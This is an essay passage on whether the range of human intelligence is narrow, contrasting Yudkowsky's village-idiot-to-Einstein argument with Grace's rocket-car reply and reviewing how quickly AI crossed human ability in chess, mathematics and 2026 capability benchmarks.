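Premises 1 and 2 depend on how humans pass on their genes, so they don't apply to machines. Because of recombination, a complex design must be nearly universal to last in a human population. But engineers can change many parts of a machine at once, keep the new design in a single system and copy it whole. A new AI model can therefore have a complicated mechanism that neither its predecessor nor any rival has, so finding such a mechanism in one model is weak evidence that other models have it.

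Copies of the same model, on the other hand, are more alike than any two people, because they share both their design and everything they learned in training. A child inherits the means to learn to read but needs years to do it, whereas a new copy of a trained model can read immediately. The distinction between inherited and learned machinery, which mattered a great deal for premise 3, hardly matters for copied models because copying reproduces both.

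It is also less clear what a machine "could learn" than what a person could. Someone who takes French lessons is the same person afterwards, but if a company trains a model further and releases the result under a new name, it isn't obvious whether the old model learned something or the company built a new one. A model may also stay fixed but keep notes in a file and consult them later. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so its notes would help its score. They accept that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Anyone who defines general intelligence as a capacity to learn has to say which of these kinds of learning count.

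### The village idiot, Einstein and the rocket cars

Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is small because human brains are similar. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he says the scale people use in everyday life runs from a village idiot to Einstein. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, and continues far to the right. He reasons that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by a few "engine tweaks". When he showed the scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be much further along.

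Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls it plausible but wrong to argue that if the human range is that narrow, AI will cross it very quickly. On that argument, a machine might be less able than any human one month and more able than Einstein soon afterwards.

Grace asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have a broken part, such as a fuel tank, that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, and they already contain nearly all the design work that goes into a fast car. A home-made car that can't yet match the slowest of them lacks that design work, so its builder can't assume it will soon be racing too. In the same way, the least able human may have almost everything that made Einstein possible, while a machine with the same test scores may have very little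 of it.

Grace also mentions that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed the level of a dead human years ago without then quickly surpassing living humans. One commenter objects that the two brains differ in the most important respect, since no electrical signals are moving through the dead one. Grace agrees, and says the point is that brains can be very similar in structure and still differ greatly in what they can do.

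The human range might also be wide for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to design a mind. Suppose most differences in intelligence come from harmful mutations. New ones keep appearing as selection removes old ones, so at any time some people carry more than others. This would produce a range of ability however long an engineer would need to make the next improvement to the human design.

The genetic evidence only partly supports that explanation, but the rest of Grace's argument doesn't depend on damage. Two undamaged cars of the same model can differ in speed because their owners chose different settings. The argument does depend on people being faster and slower versions of one design, which premise 1 and the interim conclusion imply. So Yudkowsky may be right that Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same design, but we can infer very little from that about how long a machine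 will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

Grace's reply has a gap, though. The commenter who objected to the example of the dead brain also suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace thought this unlikely, because it would be strange for people working hard on AI to have a good design and only broken examples of it. Something close to that happened with language models: most leading ones since about 2019 have used the same basic design, the transformer, and companies made them far more capable largely by adding data and computing power. A small transformer isn't broken, but its builders can improve it a great deal without inventing a new kind of machine, although doing so has taken considerable work and billions of dollars.

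### How quickly machines have crossed the human range

AI has crossed the range of human ability at very different speeds in different fields. Chess programs could win tournament games against amateurs in 1967, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster. In mid-2025, the best AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, were still below 10 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

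In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tries to place many AI models and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales for four sets of skills. The tests for one set are old, and nobody has given them to the newest models. The table shows where the best models stood on the other three in late August 2026.

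| Skills | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already crossed |
| Long tasks with many steps | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

These results are uncertain because the data cover only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. The lab ran its analysis ten times, and in four of the runs the best models still scored below the average person on abstract puzzles. Scores on the science tests also depend more on broad recall than on research ability. On one set of four-option graduate-level questions, skilled generalists scored 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

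The forecast for puzzles may already be too slow. Within weeks of it, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Two older tests in the same series help define the puzzle scale. In July, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* still listed an earlier test in the series among those on which humans led.

Even with perfect data, it would be difficult to say whether the range of human ability is narrow. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small difference in test scores can reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. Someone who gets six sums right out of ten isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Einstein may be right next to the village idiot on one reasonable scale and far away on another. The number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a better measure, because everyone agrees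 how long a year is. But that number also depends on how much money and computing power companies use, so it doesn't measure only how hard the range is to cross.

The crossing has happened at a moderate speed. In March 2023, GPT-4 could outscore most applicants on some university entrance tests. Nearly three and a half years later, by the policy lab's estimate, the best models were still only about level with skilled generalists on long tasks. In between, companies paid for models that were useful but made mistakes no competent employee would make. Under the argument that Grace rejects, AI should not have spent years being employable but limited. But chess took far longer than a few years, and in some fields machines went from poor to superhuman in about a year. Human brains are equally similar to one another in all these cases, so their similarity can't have determined the speed.
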